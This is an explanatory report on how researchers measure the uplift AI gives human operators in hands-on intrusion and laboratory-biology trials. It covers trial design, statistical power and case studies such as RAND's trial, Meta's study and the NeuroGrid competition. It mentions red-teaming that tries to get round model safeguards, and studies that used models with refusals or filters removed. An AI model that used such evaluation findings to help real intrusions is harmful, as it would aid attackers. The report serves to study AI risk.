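# Human-AI team trials of hands-on offensive tasks: measuring what AI adds to an operator

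## Hands-on trials, knowledge tests and autonomous runs

In a hands-on trial, people carry out a task themselves, on real machines or at a real laboratory bench, and researchers give an AI system to some of them but not others. When the task is one an attacker would have to perform, such as breaking into a computer network, comparing the two groups gives an estimate of what AI would add to an attacker's abilities. Researchers call this addition uplift. The trials covered here come from computer intrusion and laboratory biology.

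*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared security testers working with and without AI. The study matched testers into twenty pairs, mainly on experience, and randomly assigned one member of each pair an AI system that could run commands on their attack machine. The other member worked without AI. Each tester had an identical attack machine, an identical copy of a practice network, and eight hours to find and demonstrate as many weaknesses as possible.

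Assigning the testers at random makes the study a randomised trial. If they had chosen for themselves, the more able or more eager might have picked the AI, and it would be unclear whether the tool or the people caused a better result. Each group in the comparison is called an arm, so this study has an AI arm and a control arm. According to *STREAM (ChemBio) (2025)*, a standard for reporting such tests, the control arm in biology trials usually keeps ordinary internet access, since an attacker without AI would still have a search engine.

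What AI adds to an operator (the person carrying out the task) depends on whether it is a chatbot or an agent. A chatbot answers in text, and the operator has to judge its advice and do everything else, including typing commands, reading error messages and handling equipment. An agent is an AI model with tools, which runs commands and takes many steps by itself. Yu and colleagues gave their AI arm a coding agent, so the operator could hand over whole stretches of the work.

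### Networks and laboratories

The testers in the opening scene were doing a penetration test, an authorised attack meant to find a system's weaknesses before somebody hostile does. The authorisation names the machines that the tester may touch, and any action against a machine outside that scope is overreach, even if the machine is easy to reach.

Yu and colleagues built a network in which only an outer zone accepted connections from outside. The internal networks were behind that zone, as a company's staff computers and databases are usually behind its public website. To reach the internal networks, a tester first needs a foothold, meaning enough control over one machine to work from it towards others. The sequence of steps from first contact to final goal is called an attack chain.

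Much of the testing of AI in this field uses a simpler format, the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF). A CTF is a self-contained hacking exercise in which the participant succeeds by producing a hidden string of text. This makes scoring easy, but Yu and colleagues point out that it also removes much of what a penetration tester has to decide, including which weaknesses are worth pursuing, whether the evidence is good enough to report, and whether the next step is still in scope. A cyber range, which is a simulated network of several machines, is closer to real conditions. It lets a human or AI attacker attempt a whole attack chain without harming anyone.

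In biology the corresponding setting is the wet lab, where people work with liquids, cells and chemicals. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked for eight weeks in a biosafety level 2 laboratory. Level 2, on a scale of 1 to 4, has the equipment and rules for work with moderately hazardous agents. One arm could use the internet, and the other could also use chatbots. The researchers gave both arms goals and safety training, but no instructions for reaching the goals.

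### Four kinds of test

Hands-on trials are the slowest and rarest way to find out whether an AI system is dangerous. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, described a wider range of methods in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024): automated question sets, red-teaming, human uplift evaluations and evaluations of agents. Red-teaming here means that experts probe a model and try to get round its safeguards. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues complain in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that it often ends when the model produces something harmful. It therefore leaves open whether anybody could have used the output.

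AISI's category of human uplift evaluations is broad enough to cover studies in which people answer questions, write plans or do the work itself. These studies need to be separated because they measure different things.

A knowledge test is a set of questions with answers that can be marked. Usually the model answers alone, but a person using the model can take the same test. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested biology novices this way on eight sets of problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Yet the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so even on a knowledge test, a model's own score is a poor guide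 to what its user will achieve. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the novices were not making full use of the models.

In a written-plan study, participants draft a plan or procedure and experts grade it. In another version, a model writes the plan instead. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a trial of this version at AISI that used a harmless task, genetically modifying a petunia. An automatic grader passed many of the plans as feasible, but when human experts checked a small sample of those, they marked down more than 70%, mostly for one missing detail on which the grader had been lenient. Pencharz and colleagues had a more fundamental concern that a written task doesn't test troubleshooting. Laboratory work involves trial and error, and the main obstacle may well be working out why an experiment failed.

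An agent-only run has no human operator. Researchers give an agent a goal, tools and a budget of time or computing, and see how far it gets. Such runs are common in computer security, where the whole task takes place on machines. Results can differ considerably between short exercises and long chains of steps. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert-level tasks in AISI's set of narrow cyber exercises, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On a cyber range that simulates a 32-step intrusion into a company network, it completed the full chain in 2 of 10 attempts. Such figures go out of date quickly, because AISI has found that the length of the narrow cyber tasks that models can finish alone doubles every few months.

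In a hands-on trial, people carry out the real task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation (2026)*, a set of proposed standards, distinguishes randomised trials from benchmarks, which use a fixed set of test items to score a model's outputs. A randomised trial randomly assigns people to work with or without AI and measures the effect on what they do.

### One intrusion, tested four ways

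An invented example illustrates the differences. A small simulated shipping company has a public booking website and, behind it, an internal network with a payroll server. The task is to read one marked file on that server within a day.

For a knowledge test, the researchers would turn the break-in into questions, such as which type of weakness is most likely given a description of the booking site. A high score would mean that the model, or the person using it, knows the relevant facts. But an operator working on the network isn't given that description. They have to notice the weak spot among dozens of sound pages and, when an attempt fails, work out whether the whole idea was wrong or only a detail.

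In a written-plan study, participants would read a page about the company and spend an afternoon writing out a route from the website to the payroll server. Expert graders could then judge whether the steps make sense and come in a workable order. But they could easily give a high mark to a plan that assumes something false about an internal machine, because the participant never had to test the plan on that machine.

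In an agent-only run, the researchers would give the agent the goal and an attack machine, then leave it alone until time ran out. If the agent read the file, they would know that this intrusion no longer needs a skilled person to carry it out. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have got stuck at the website on a problem that an operator could have fixed with one sentence of advice.

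A hands-on trial would have two arms of people attack the network, one with the AI and one without, and record how far each person got. If clearly more people in the AI arm reached the payroll server, the AI would be the likely reason, because people were assigned to the arms at random. The researchers would still not know what the people contributed, because an operator who approves everything the agent proposes can get the same score as one who steers it throughout.

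For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues want every uplift study to include three conditions: people with their usual tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Comparing assisted people with unassisted people gives the uplift. Comparing assisted people with the AI alone shows whether the person added anything or only passed on the model's work. Yu and colleagues included an agent-only run with the same model, network and time budget as their AI arm, and the agent did not gain a foothold on any internal machine. Because this was a single run, it is more useful as a reference point than as a measurement of what the agent could do.

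Even a well-run trial measures only how one AI system affects one group of people on one task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises against reading a single trial as evidence about AI in general.

### The written-plan studies of 2024

The first prominent human studies of AI and biological weapons tested planning. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published one of them, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), in January 2024. The researchers formed 15 cells of three people, who played attackers in one of four fictional scenarios. Each cell had seven weeks to write an operation plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. Some cells had only the internet, while others also had one of two chatbots from the summer of 2023.

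Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, graded the plans from 1 to 9 on biological feasibility ($B$) and on operational feasibility ($O$). Mouton and colleagues combined the two into a viability score by taking the geometric mean:

$$V = \sqrt{B \times O}$$

Viability is the geometric mean of the scores for the two halves of a plan, because an attack needs both halves to work. A plan that scores 9 on one half and 1 on the other gets a viability of 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5.

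Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between plans written with a chatbot and plans written without one. This is weak evidence that the chatbots were no help, because only four of the fifteen cells had the internet but no chatbot. The researchers also thought that differences in the members' skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to AI.

OpenAI published a larger study in the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Its 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, then its leading model. The biologists in the GPT-4 group used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions.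 Participants worked individually, in supervised sessions of up to five hours, on five written research tasks that covered successive stages of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which came from the GPT-4 group.

With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy rose by an average of 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and with 100 people the study could have detected only very large effects. OpenAI also acknowledged that language models write at length, while a person searching the web may find a detail they think is important and still not write it down. Part of the gain in completeness may therefore come from longer answers.

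OpenAI interpreted its results as a possible mild uplift, while Mouton and colleagues interpreted theirs as no uplift. The findings hardly contradict each other, because the studies differed in whether participants worked in teams or alone, whether they had weeks or hours, and whether the models were public or unrestricted. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither study should be considered conclusive. Later models seem to have made a larger difference to this kind of writing. AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a demanding virology procedure with AI as with the internet alone, as reported in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

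Neither January 2024 study showed whether anyone could have done the practical work, and OpenAI said that it had not tested physical construction. In July, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024), an American government laboratory, made the same point about its earlier written experiments with OpenAI and announced a laboratory study using harmless stand-in tasks. It planned to let participants show the model images and speak to it, which the text-only experiments had not allowed. An early laboratory pilot with novices, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory (2025)*, examined practical skill, including tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to put into words.

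Knowledge tests became less useful for ruling out risks as models improved. While models scored below experts, a company could cite the scores to help rule out a risk. But by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to Luca Righetti's post for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A score above the experts' didn't show whether a novice with the same model could do the work. To find that out, researchers had to watch novices try.

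Righetti helped run Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. In computer security, AISI commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted intrusion tasks, half of them with AI. Within a month of publishing that report, RAND released *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI agents with human performance.

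## Uplift as a measured difference between groups

Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with access to AI and what similar people achieve without it. The same person can't make a first attempt at a task both with and without AI. A tester who has broken into a network with an agent's help, for example, already knows the way in. Researchers therefore compare groups, which lets them estimate the average effect of access but not the effect on any particular participant.

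Other people use "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, OpenAI rarely uses the word, and has used it for changes between versions of a model. A measured uplift can be zero or negative, although the word suggests that AI always helps. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had worked on such trials. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement.

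### The formulas

Take the invented shipping company again, where the task is to read a marked file on the payroll server within a day. Let $p_0$ be the share of people who succeed alone, $p_1$ the share who succeed with AI, and $p_A$ the share of agent-only runs that succeed. Three comparisons follow:

- the uplift as a difference, $p_1 - p_0$
- the uplift as a ratio, $p_1 / p_0$
- the gain over the agent, $p_1 - p_A$

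The table works these out for three invented trials.

| Trial | $p_0$ | $p_1$ | $p_A$ | $p_1 - p_0$ | $p_1 / p_0$ | $p_1 - p_A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent, useful to people | 10% | 40% | 5% | +30 points | 4.0 | +35 points |
| Strong agent, held back by people | 10% | 40% | 60% | +30 points | 4.0 | −20 points |
| Misleading agent | 50% | 40% | 20% | −10 points | 0.8 | +20 points |

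The difference in success rates gives the number of extra successes, so an uplift of 30 percentage points means 30 more break-ins for every 100 people who try. The ratio is easier to compare across tasks with different scoring, and Vaccaro and colleagues recommend it as the main measure in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. But it can mislead when success is rare. Going from 1% to 3% triples the success rate but adds two successes per 100 people, while going from 30% to 50% multiplies it by about 1.7 and adds 20.

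If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio of aided to unaided success rates is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the AI has given people a new ability. But the warning should depend on the true unaided rate being zero, which a trial can't establish. If none of 75 unaided people succeed, the true rate could still be almost 4%.

The first two trials in the table have the same uplift, yet they describe very different situations. In the second, an attacker would do better to leave the agent alone. A stricter test therefore asks whether people with AI beat both alternatives:

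$$p_1 > \max(p_0, p_A)$$

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of earlier experiments, uses the term "human augmentation" when a person with AI outperforms the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" when the combination outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Synergy is much harder to achieve. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured each effect in standard deviations so that they could compare tasks scored in different ways. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

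Those results varied widely and came from many kinds of peer-reviewed experiments, so they don't predict what would happen in an intrusion. They do show that uplift can be large even when people make the AI's performance worse. To tell whether this is happening, researchers need a good estimate of $p_A$, which takes more than one run because an agent that succeeds half the time will fail a single run half the time.

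### Completion, progress and speed

The outcome in the formulas above is whether each person completed the task. Completion is closest to what matters in an attack, but someone who failed at the last step scores the same as someone who never started. Researchers can instead record how many steps each person completed. Hong and colleagues divided their laboratory tasks into 22 monitored steps so they could compare progress even where few people finished.

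Some tasks have no single point of completion. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, two experts rated the severity of each weakness that a tester found, and the tester's score was the sum of the points. The researchers also counted the findings, measured their breadth, and recorded any overreach. For outcomes like these, uplift is the difference between the two groups' averages.

Speed is harder to compare, because only people who finish have a finishing time. Suppose ten people work alone for up to eight hours, and only the two most skilled finish, in three and four hours. Their average is 3.5 hours. Ten similar people then work with AI. The two most skilled finish in two and three hours, and four weaker participants, who would have failed alone, finish in six, six, seven and seven. The average finishing time rises to 5.2 hours, so the AI appears to slow people down, although it made the skilled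 people faster and enabled four others to finish.

The bias can also go the other way, for instance if the AI leads slower workers to give up. Aguirre and colleagues report that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because the AI may have changed which novices finished.

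One solution is to include everyone in the average, recording the full time limit for those who don't finish. In the invented example, the average time is then 7.1 hours without AI and 6.3 hours with it, so the AI no longer appears to slow people down. Hong and colleagues used a version of this method to compare speed.

### How large an effect a trial can detect

Two groups will usually differ by chance, even if the AI has no effect. Researchers therefore decide in advance how strong the evidence must be before they call a difference significant. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, an AI that has no effect will still appear to help significantly in about one trial in twenty. Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects a real effect of a given size.

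Suppose a trial has 75 people in each arm ($n = 75$) and 6% succeed unaided. To have an 80% chance of detecting the uplift, the true success rate with AI must be high enough that

$$p_1 - p_0 \geq 1.645\sqrt{\frac{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{n}} + 0.842\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average of $p_0$ and $p_1$. The first term is the difference that the trial has to observe before the result is significant. The second is the extra margin that the true effect needs so that bad luck hides it in only one trial in five.

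With $p_1 = 19.4\%$, the two terms are about 8.9 and 4.5 percentage points, which add up to the 13.4-point gap between 6% and 19.4%. The AI arm therefore needs a success rate of roughly 19%, more than three times the unaided rate. This is fourteen or fifteen successes with AI against four or five without. Fisher's exact test, which Hong and colleagues used because it suits small counts, is slightly stricter and would require between 20% and 21%.

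This trial could easily miss a smaller effect. If AI doubled the success rate from 6% to 12%, the trial would detect the change only about 36% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 280 people per arm.

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks, and calculated that 75 people per arm would give them 90% power. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Completion was well below even those forecasts in both arms. The researchers calculated afterwards that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which at such low rates is close to a doubling of the success rate.

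Many trials are smaller. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people per arm and 6% unaided success, the AI arm would need a success rate of about 22% to give the trial the same 80% power.

### What "no significant uplift" means

Suppose the trial with 75 people per arm ends with five successes without AI and seven with it. The ratio is 1.4, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 4.2, so the result is compatible with an AI that halves people's chances and with one that quadruples them. It would be correct to report "no significant uplift", but the trial can't support the much stronger claim of "no uplift".

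The result still makes very large effects unlikely. If AI had raised the true success rate fivefold, to 30%, the trial would have had about a 99% chance of detecting it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers choose the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase, and recruit enough people for at least 95% power to detect it. The invented trial meets that standard for a fivefold increase, but researchers concerned about a doubling would need a much larger trial.

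They also recommend an equivalence test for researchers who want to claim that a model is safe. The researchers set limits in advance, such as a ratio no higher than two, and test whether they can conclude from the data that the true effect is within them. A small trial will usually fail this test because its confidence interval is wide, whereas with an ordinary significance test, a smaller trial is more likely to produce a reassuring result.

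Small sample size is a serious problem in some early studies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an eight-participant laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift and reported no statistical test. If eight people were split evenly between two arms, even three successes with AI and none without would not be statistically significant at the 5% level.

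Researchers disagree about how strict the significance test should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. In the invented trial, a one-sided test at that level would raise the required success rate from 19% to about 26%. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Their argument seems stronger for decisions about releasing a model, since the stricter threshold makes it easier to miss a real danger.

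*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* treats uplift studies as mainly descriptive and gives less weight to formal power calculations. On this view, a trial can be useful because researchers see how people work with AI, including how a rare success happens. The paper suggests at least 100 people in the AI arm as a starting point for observing an outcome that occurs in about 1% of participants. With 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one case is still only 63%.

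A null result also applies only to the route that participants tried. One person whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that researchers have to restrict the routes to make a study manageable, and that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others.

### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

A floor effect occurs when nearly everyone fails, with or without AI. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, almost nobody completed the harder attack chains, so those chains revealed little about whether AI helps people complete them. The AI might not have helped at all, or it might have helped people get much further without finishing.

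A ceiling effect occurs when nearly everyone succeeds. If 95% of people succeed unaided, the largest possible uplift is five percentage points. Even if all 75 people in the AI arm succeeded, an exact test would find a significant difference only about a third of the time, because the control arm would need at least five failures and would have fewer than four on average.

Hacking competitions now show strong ceiling effects. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed six years of data from picoCTF, a mainly educational competition run by Carnegie Mellon University. Between 2021 and 2025, the teams ranked sixth to fiftieth solved between 71% and 92% of the hard challenges each year. In 2026 they solved all of them. The top fifty teams had identical scores, so the organisers could rank them only by speed. Across the whole field, however, the solve rate for hard challenges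 was still just above 18%. A challenge can therefore fail to distinguish between experts even when most participants can't solve it.

Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most plausible main cause of the change. They can't prove this from their data, because different people entered each year and the researchers did not observe which tools the entrants used.

Researchers can reduce both effects by including tasks of different difficulty and recording intermediate steps. They can also try the tasks on a few people first, although Hong and colleagues did that and still underestimated how hard theirs would be.

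### How trials make the groups comparable

Even with random assignment, the arms will differ somewhat by chance, and in a small trial the difference can be large. Suppose researchers randomly divide 40 testers, ten of them veterans, into two arms of 20. There is a 27% chance that one arm will get at least seven of the veterans.

Matched pairs reduce this risk because researchers can compare each assisted tester with a similar unassisted one. Yu and colleagues used such pairs and also took experience with language models into account. If researchers only record which member of each pair did better, the AI user has to win in at least 15 of 20 pairs for the result to be significant at a one-sided 5% level. The design depends on good matching, and when one person drops out, their partner has no match.

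In a third design, each person serves as their own control by doing one task with AI and another without it. Stable differences between people then cancel out, so the trial needs fewer participants. But people learn from the first task, and anyone who starts with AI may use what they learned from it in the unaided task. Researchers have to randomise the order and find two tasks of similar difficulty where solving one doesn't reveal the solution to the other. This is difficult for an eight-week laboratory course or a long attack chain, so separate groups are often more practical.

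Even when participants are assigned well, later problems can distort the comparison, for example if people in the control arm secretly use AI. Suppose the true success rates are 6% without AI and 20% with it, and one in ten control participants uses AI. The control arm's success rate rises to 7.4%, and the measured uplift shrinks from 14 points to 12.6. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control arm's devices and network. Four of the 76 people in that arm still reported occasional use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

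Participants also know whether they have an AI, and their expectations may change how hard they try. Unlike in a drug trial, researchers can't give the control arm a convincing placebo, but they can hide the assignment from the people who judge the results. In Hong and colleagues' trial, couriers mixed samples from both arms before the assessors saw them.

The AI may change during a trial. Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone planning a cybersecurity study who saw a model start refusing more requests after an update. If an update reaches everyone in the AI arm at once, the comparison is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product.

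*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for reporting uplift. A sound claim includes the people and the task, the AI access they were assigned, the size and uncertainty of the effect, the alternative without that access, and the period of the study. The alternative needs to be specific because uplift over internet search is a different quantity from uplift over an older AI model.

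### A hard case: the NeuroGrid competition

In November 2025, the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box held NeuroGrid, a 72-hour capture-the-flag competition with 36 challenges. The company's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares the 958 human-only teams with the 120 AI-agent teams that attempted at least one challenge. The study has several times more participants than any hands-on trial described so far, and the company calls it a "controlled comparison".

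AI teams solved challenges at a higher rate than human teams in every broad category the company reports. For each challenge, the company divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate, then averaged these ratios.

| Challenges or teams | Average ratio of AI to human solve rates |
|---|---|
| Very easy challenges | 2.40 |
| Medium challenges | 3.89 |
| Hard challenges | 2.97 |
| All teams | 3.2 |
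| Top 25% of teams | 2.84 |
| Top 10% of teams | 2.3 |
| Top 5% of teams | 1.69 |

The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. No AI team solved three of the challenges.

The headline ratio of 3.2 depends heavily on the method of averaging. Suppose human teams solve one challenge 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, while AI teams solve them 60% and 5% of the time. The ratios are 1.2 and 5, which average 3.1, but AI teams produce only about 1.3 times as many solutions in total. Averaging the ratios gives a rarely solved challenge as much influence as one that is often solved.

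Other measures from the same competition show a smaller advantage for AI teams. Of the 120 AI teams, 87 solved at least one challenge (72.5%, though Hack The Box reports 73.3%), compared with 441 of 958 human teams (46%), a ratio of 1.6. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, Hack The Box reports average solve rates of 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7. This last comparison has the same weakness as comparing finishing times, because it leaves out teams that solved nothing.

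Whether uplift appears to grow or shrink with difficulty depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. AI teams solved 42.6% of very easy challenges and human teams solved 19.1%. On easy challenges, the figures were 20.1% and 5.9%. From very easy to easy challenges, the ratio rises from 2.2 to 3.4, while the difference falls from 23.5 percentage points to 14.2.

None of these figures estimates how much the AI helped, because the teams chose their own side. Suppose skilled teams solve 30% of challenges, unskilled teams solve 5%, and AI makes no difference to either. If 60% of the AI teams are skilled but only 10% of the human teams are, the AI side will solve 20% and the human side 7.5%, a ratio of 2.7 that comes entirely from the difference in skill.

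There is reason to expect such a difference at NeuroGrid. AI entrants had to connect an agent to the competition's systems, which would have discouraged casual players. But some of the strongest human hackers may have preferred the human contest, which would bias the comparison the other way. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would only estimate the difference between two unlike groups more precisely.

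It is also unclear what the AI teams' results measure. Hack The Box describes AI teams with human oversight, whereas 0ca (2025), in *Neurogrid CTF*, describes an AI-only contest in which agents competed autonomously. 0ca came fifth without solving any challenge by hand, mostly starting agents and prompting them to try something else when they gave up. For five challenges, though, 0ca worked with a model more interactively. Results like these mix $p_1$ and $p_A$. 0ca also switched between several models and tools during the competition, partly to save money, so even one team's results don't measure a single AI system.

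The narrowing gap among top teams is weak evidence that AI helps experts less. Hack The Box selected these groups by final ranking, so any effect of AI had already influenced which teams were in them. The top 5% also includes only six of the 120 AI teams, compared with 48 of the 958 human teams. Comparing the best total from each group favors the human teams, because the best of 958 teams tends to score higher than the best of 120 even if the groups are equally able.

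The speed results are also unclear. According to Hack The Box's report, AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved challenges, and the top 5% were about four times as fast as their human counterparts. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were slightly slower on average. Hack The Box said in a press release that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower. Solving times exclude failed attempts, so even if the sources agreed on a figure, it could reflect differences in which teams solved which challenges.

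Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, published in August 2026, reports figures from another competition, the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark. Competitors registered 93 agent accounts across 54 teams, 46 of them active. Agent accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. They appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, observes that the teams that least needed help brought agents. This is self-selection again, and Hack The Box acknowledges that the association doesn't prove that agents improved the teams' results.

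The company also found that 15 teams completed every challenge in 2026, compared with three in 2025 and two in 2024. The median solve came 13.8 hours into the 2026 event, down from 26.1 hours in 2024. The challenges and competitors changed between years, and the company acknowledges that it can't isolate a single cause, but it describes AI as a leading one.

Hack The Box has a commercial interest in how people read these numbers. It sells training for security staff and AI agents, and in its NeuroGrid report it advises security executives to invest in training people to direct AI. The finding that AI makes teams much more productive, but only with skilled people in charge, supports that advice. The company could test this finding by randomly assigning agents to some of the teams that register for its next competition.

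## Novices attempting intrusions with chatbots

In July 2024 Meta, which develops the Llama models, published an early study comparing how people hack with and without a chatbot. RAND's trial for AISI began a year later, with more people, more time, stronger models and random assignment. Neither study found a clear uplift in completed intrusions, but both found signs that chatbots helped novices with the early steps.

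### Meta's study of its own staff

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 62 Meta employees. Half had experience in offensive security and half counted as novices, although everyone had to know how to use a Linux terminal.

Each participant spent an hour attacking a practice machine using a search engine, then an hour on a different machine using a search engine and Llama 3 405B. The chatbot had no safety filters. It was not connected to the machines, so participants copied text between it and their terminal.

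The researchers divided each attack into four phases: finding out what was running on the target, identifying a weakness, using it to run commands, and taking full control. Participants timed themselves, and the study lead corrected their times using records of what they had typed.

The 31 novices completed 39 of a possible 124 phases with the chatbot, compared with 32 without it. Experts completed 6% fewer phases with the chatbot. No novice took full control of a machine in either hour, although both machines were among the easiest that Hack The Box offers.

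To compare speed without leaving out people who never finished, Wan and colleagues used a log-rank test. Each time somebody completes a phase, the test compares the completions in the AI condition with the number expected by chance:

$$O - E = \sum_j \left(d_{1j} - d_j\,\frac{n_{1j}}{n_j}\right)$$

Here $d_j$ is the number of completions at moment $j$, $n_j$ is the number of people still working on the phase, and the subscript 1 marks those with AI. If ten people are still working with AI and twenty without, we would expect a third of the next completions to come from the AI condition if AI made no difference. A total well above zero means people with AI are finishing sooner.

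The p-value was 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts. If the chatbot made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed among novices about one time in three.

Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because everyone used the chatbot in the second hour. The researchers randomised the order of the machines to account for differences in difficulty, but they didn't randomise which hour included the chatbot. Participants may have done better in the second hour because they had just practised. Practice could also explain why the novices improved and the experts, who already knew the methods, didn't. Participants may also have done worse in the second hour because sessions overran into their meetings. One person lost time by letting the chatbot finish its long answers, thinking the observers would want the complete output.

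Of the 31 novices, 22 said they learned faster with the chatbot, and 22 said it reduced their mental effort. But those who rated it higher improved their speed hardly more than the others (all correlations were below 0.2), so a survey would have been a poor substitute for timing them.

Wan and colleagues call the uplift "negligible", and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on the models, calls it "insignificant". "Negligible" is too strong. A rough calculation that treats the phases as independent puts the true ratio of phases novices completed with the chatbot to those completed without it anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.9, so the chatbot could have slightly reduced what novices got done or nearly doubled it. Wan and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that they could have detected only large effects. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that researchers make such limits clear when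 they report a small uplift study.

Testing a chatbot that assists a human was reasonable in 2024, because attackers still had to do most of the work themselves. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) found no evidence yet that language models could complete several phases of an attack without human intervention. Wan and colleagues also tested Llama 3 405B as an agent against a Windows machine, and all its attempts to exploit a weakness failed.

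### The RAND trial

AISI commissioned RAND's trial because little was known about how AI affects attackers below expert level. Aguirre and colleagues compared the trial's two arms (157 people) across skill tiers that included novices and more technical participants, some with a cybersecurity background. The control arm never had AI, so, unlike in Meta's study, gains from practice could not be mistaken for uplift from AI.

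Sperisen and colleagues report in their follow-up study that participants had eight hours to attempt three complete attack chains of varying difficulty. The chains covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. They were CTF challenges made up of successive questions, so the researchers could score early progress as well as completion.

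Participants in the AI arm used several leading models as chatbots: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models kept their usual safeguards and refused at least one request from half of these participants. The trial therefore measured the uplift from commercial products as ordinary users encounter them, whereas Meta had removed the filters.

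The estimated uplift from AI in completing whole chains was generally not statistically significant in any skill tier. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was significant.

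A trial of this size can't measure an 18-point gain precisely once the participants are divided by skill. Suppose each arm had 39 novices and 39 technical participants, and AI raised novices' completion of the easiest chain from 20% to 38%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −2 to +38 percentage points, so the data would be consistent with no effect or with one about twice as large as observed.

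The difference between novices' and technical participants' gains is even less certain. If technical participants went from 40% to 45%, novices gained 13 points more, with a confidence interval from about −16 to +42. The trial would need about 320 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 1,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size with a one-sided 5% test.

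### Onboarding and execution uplift

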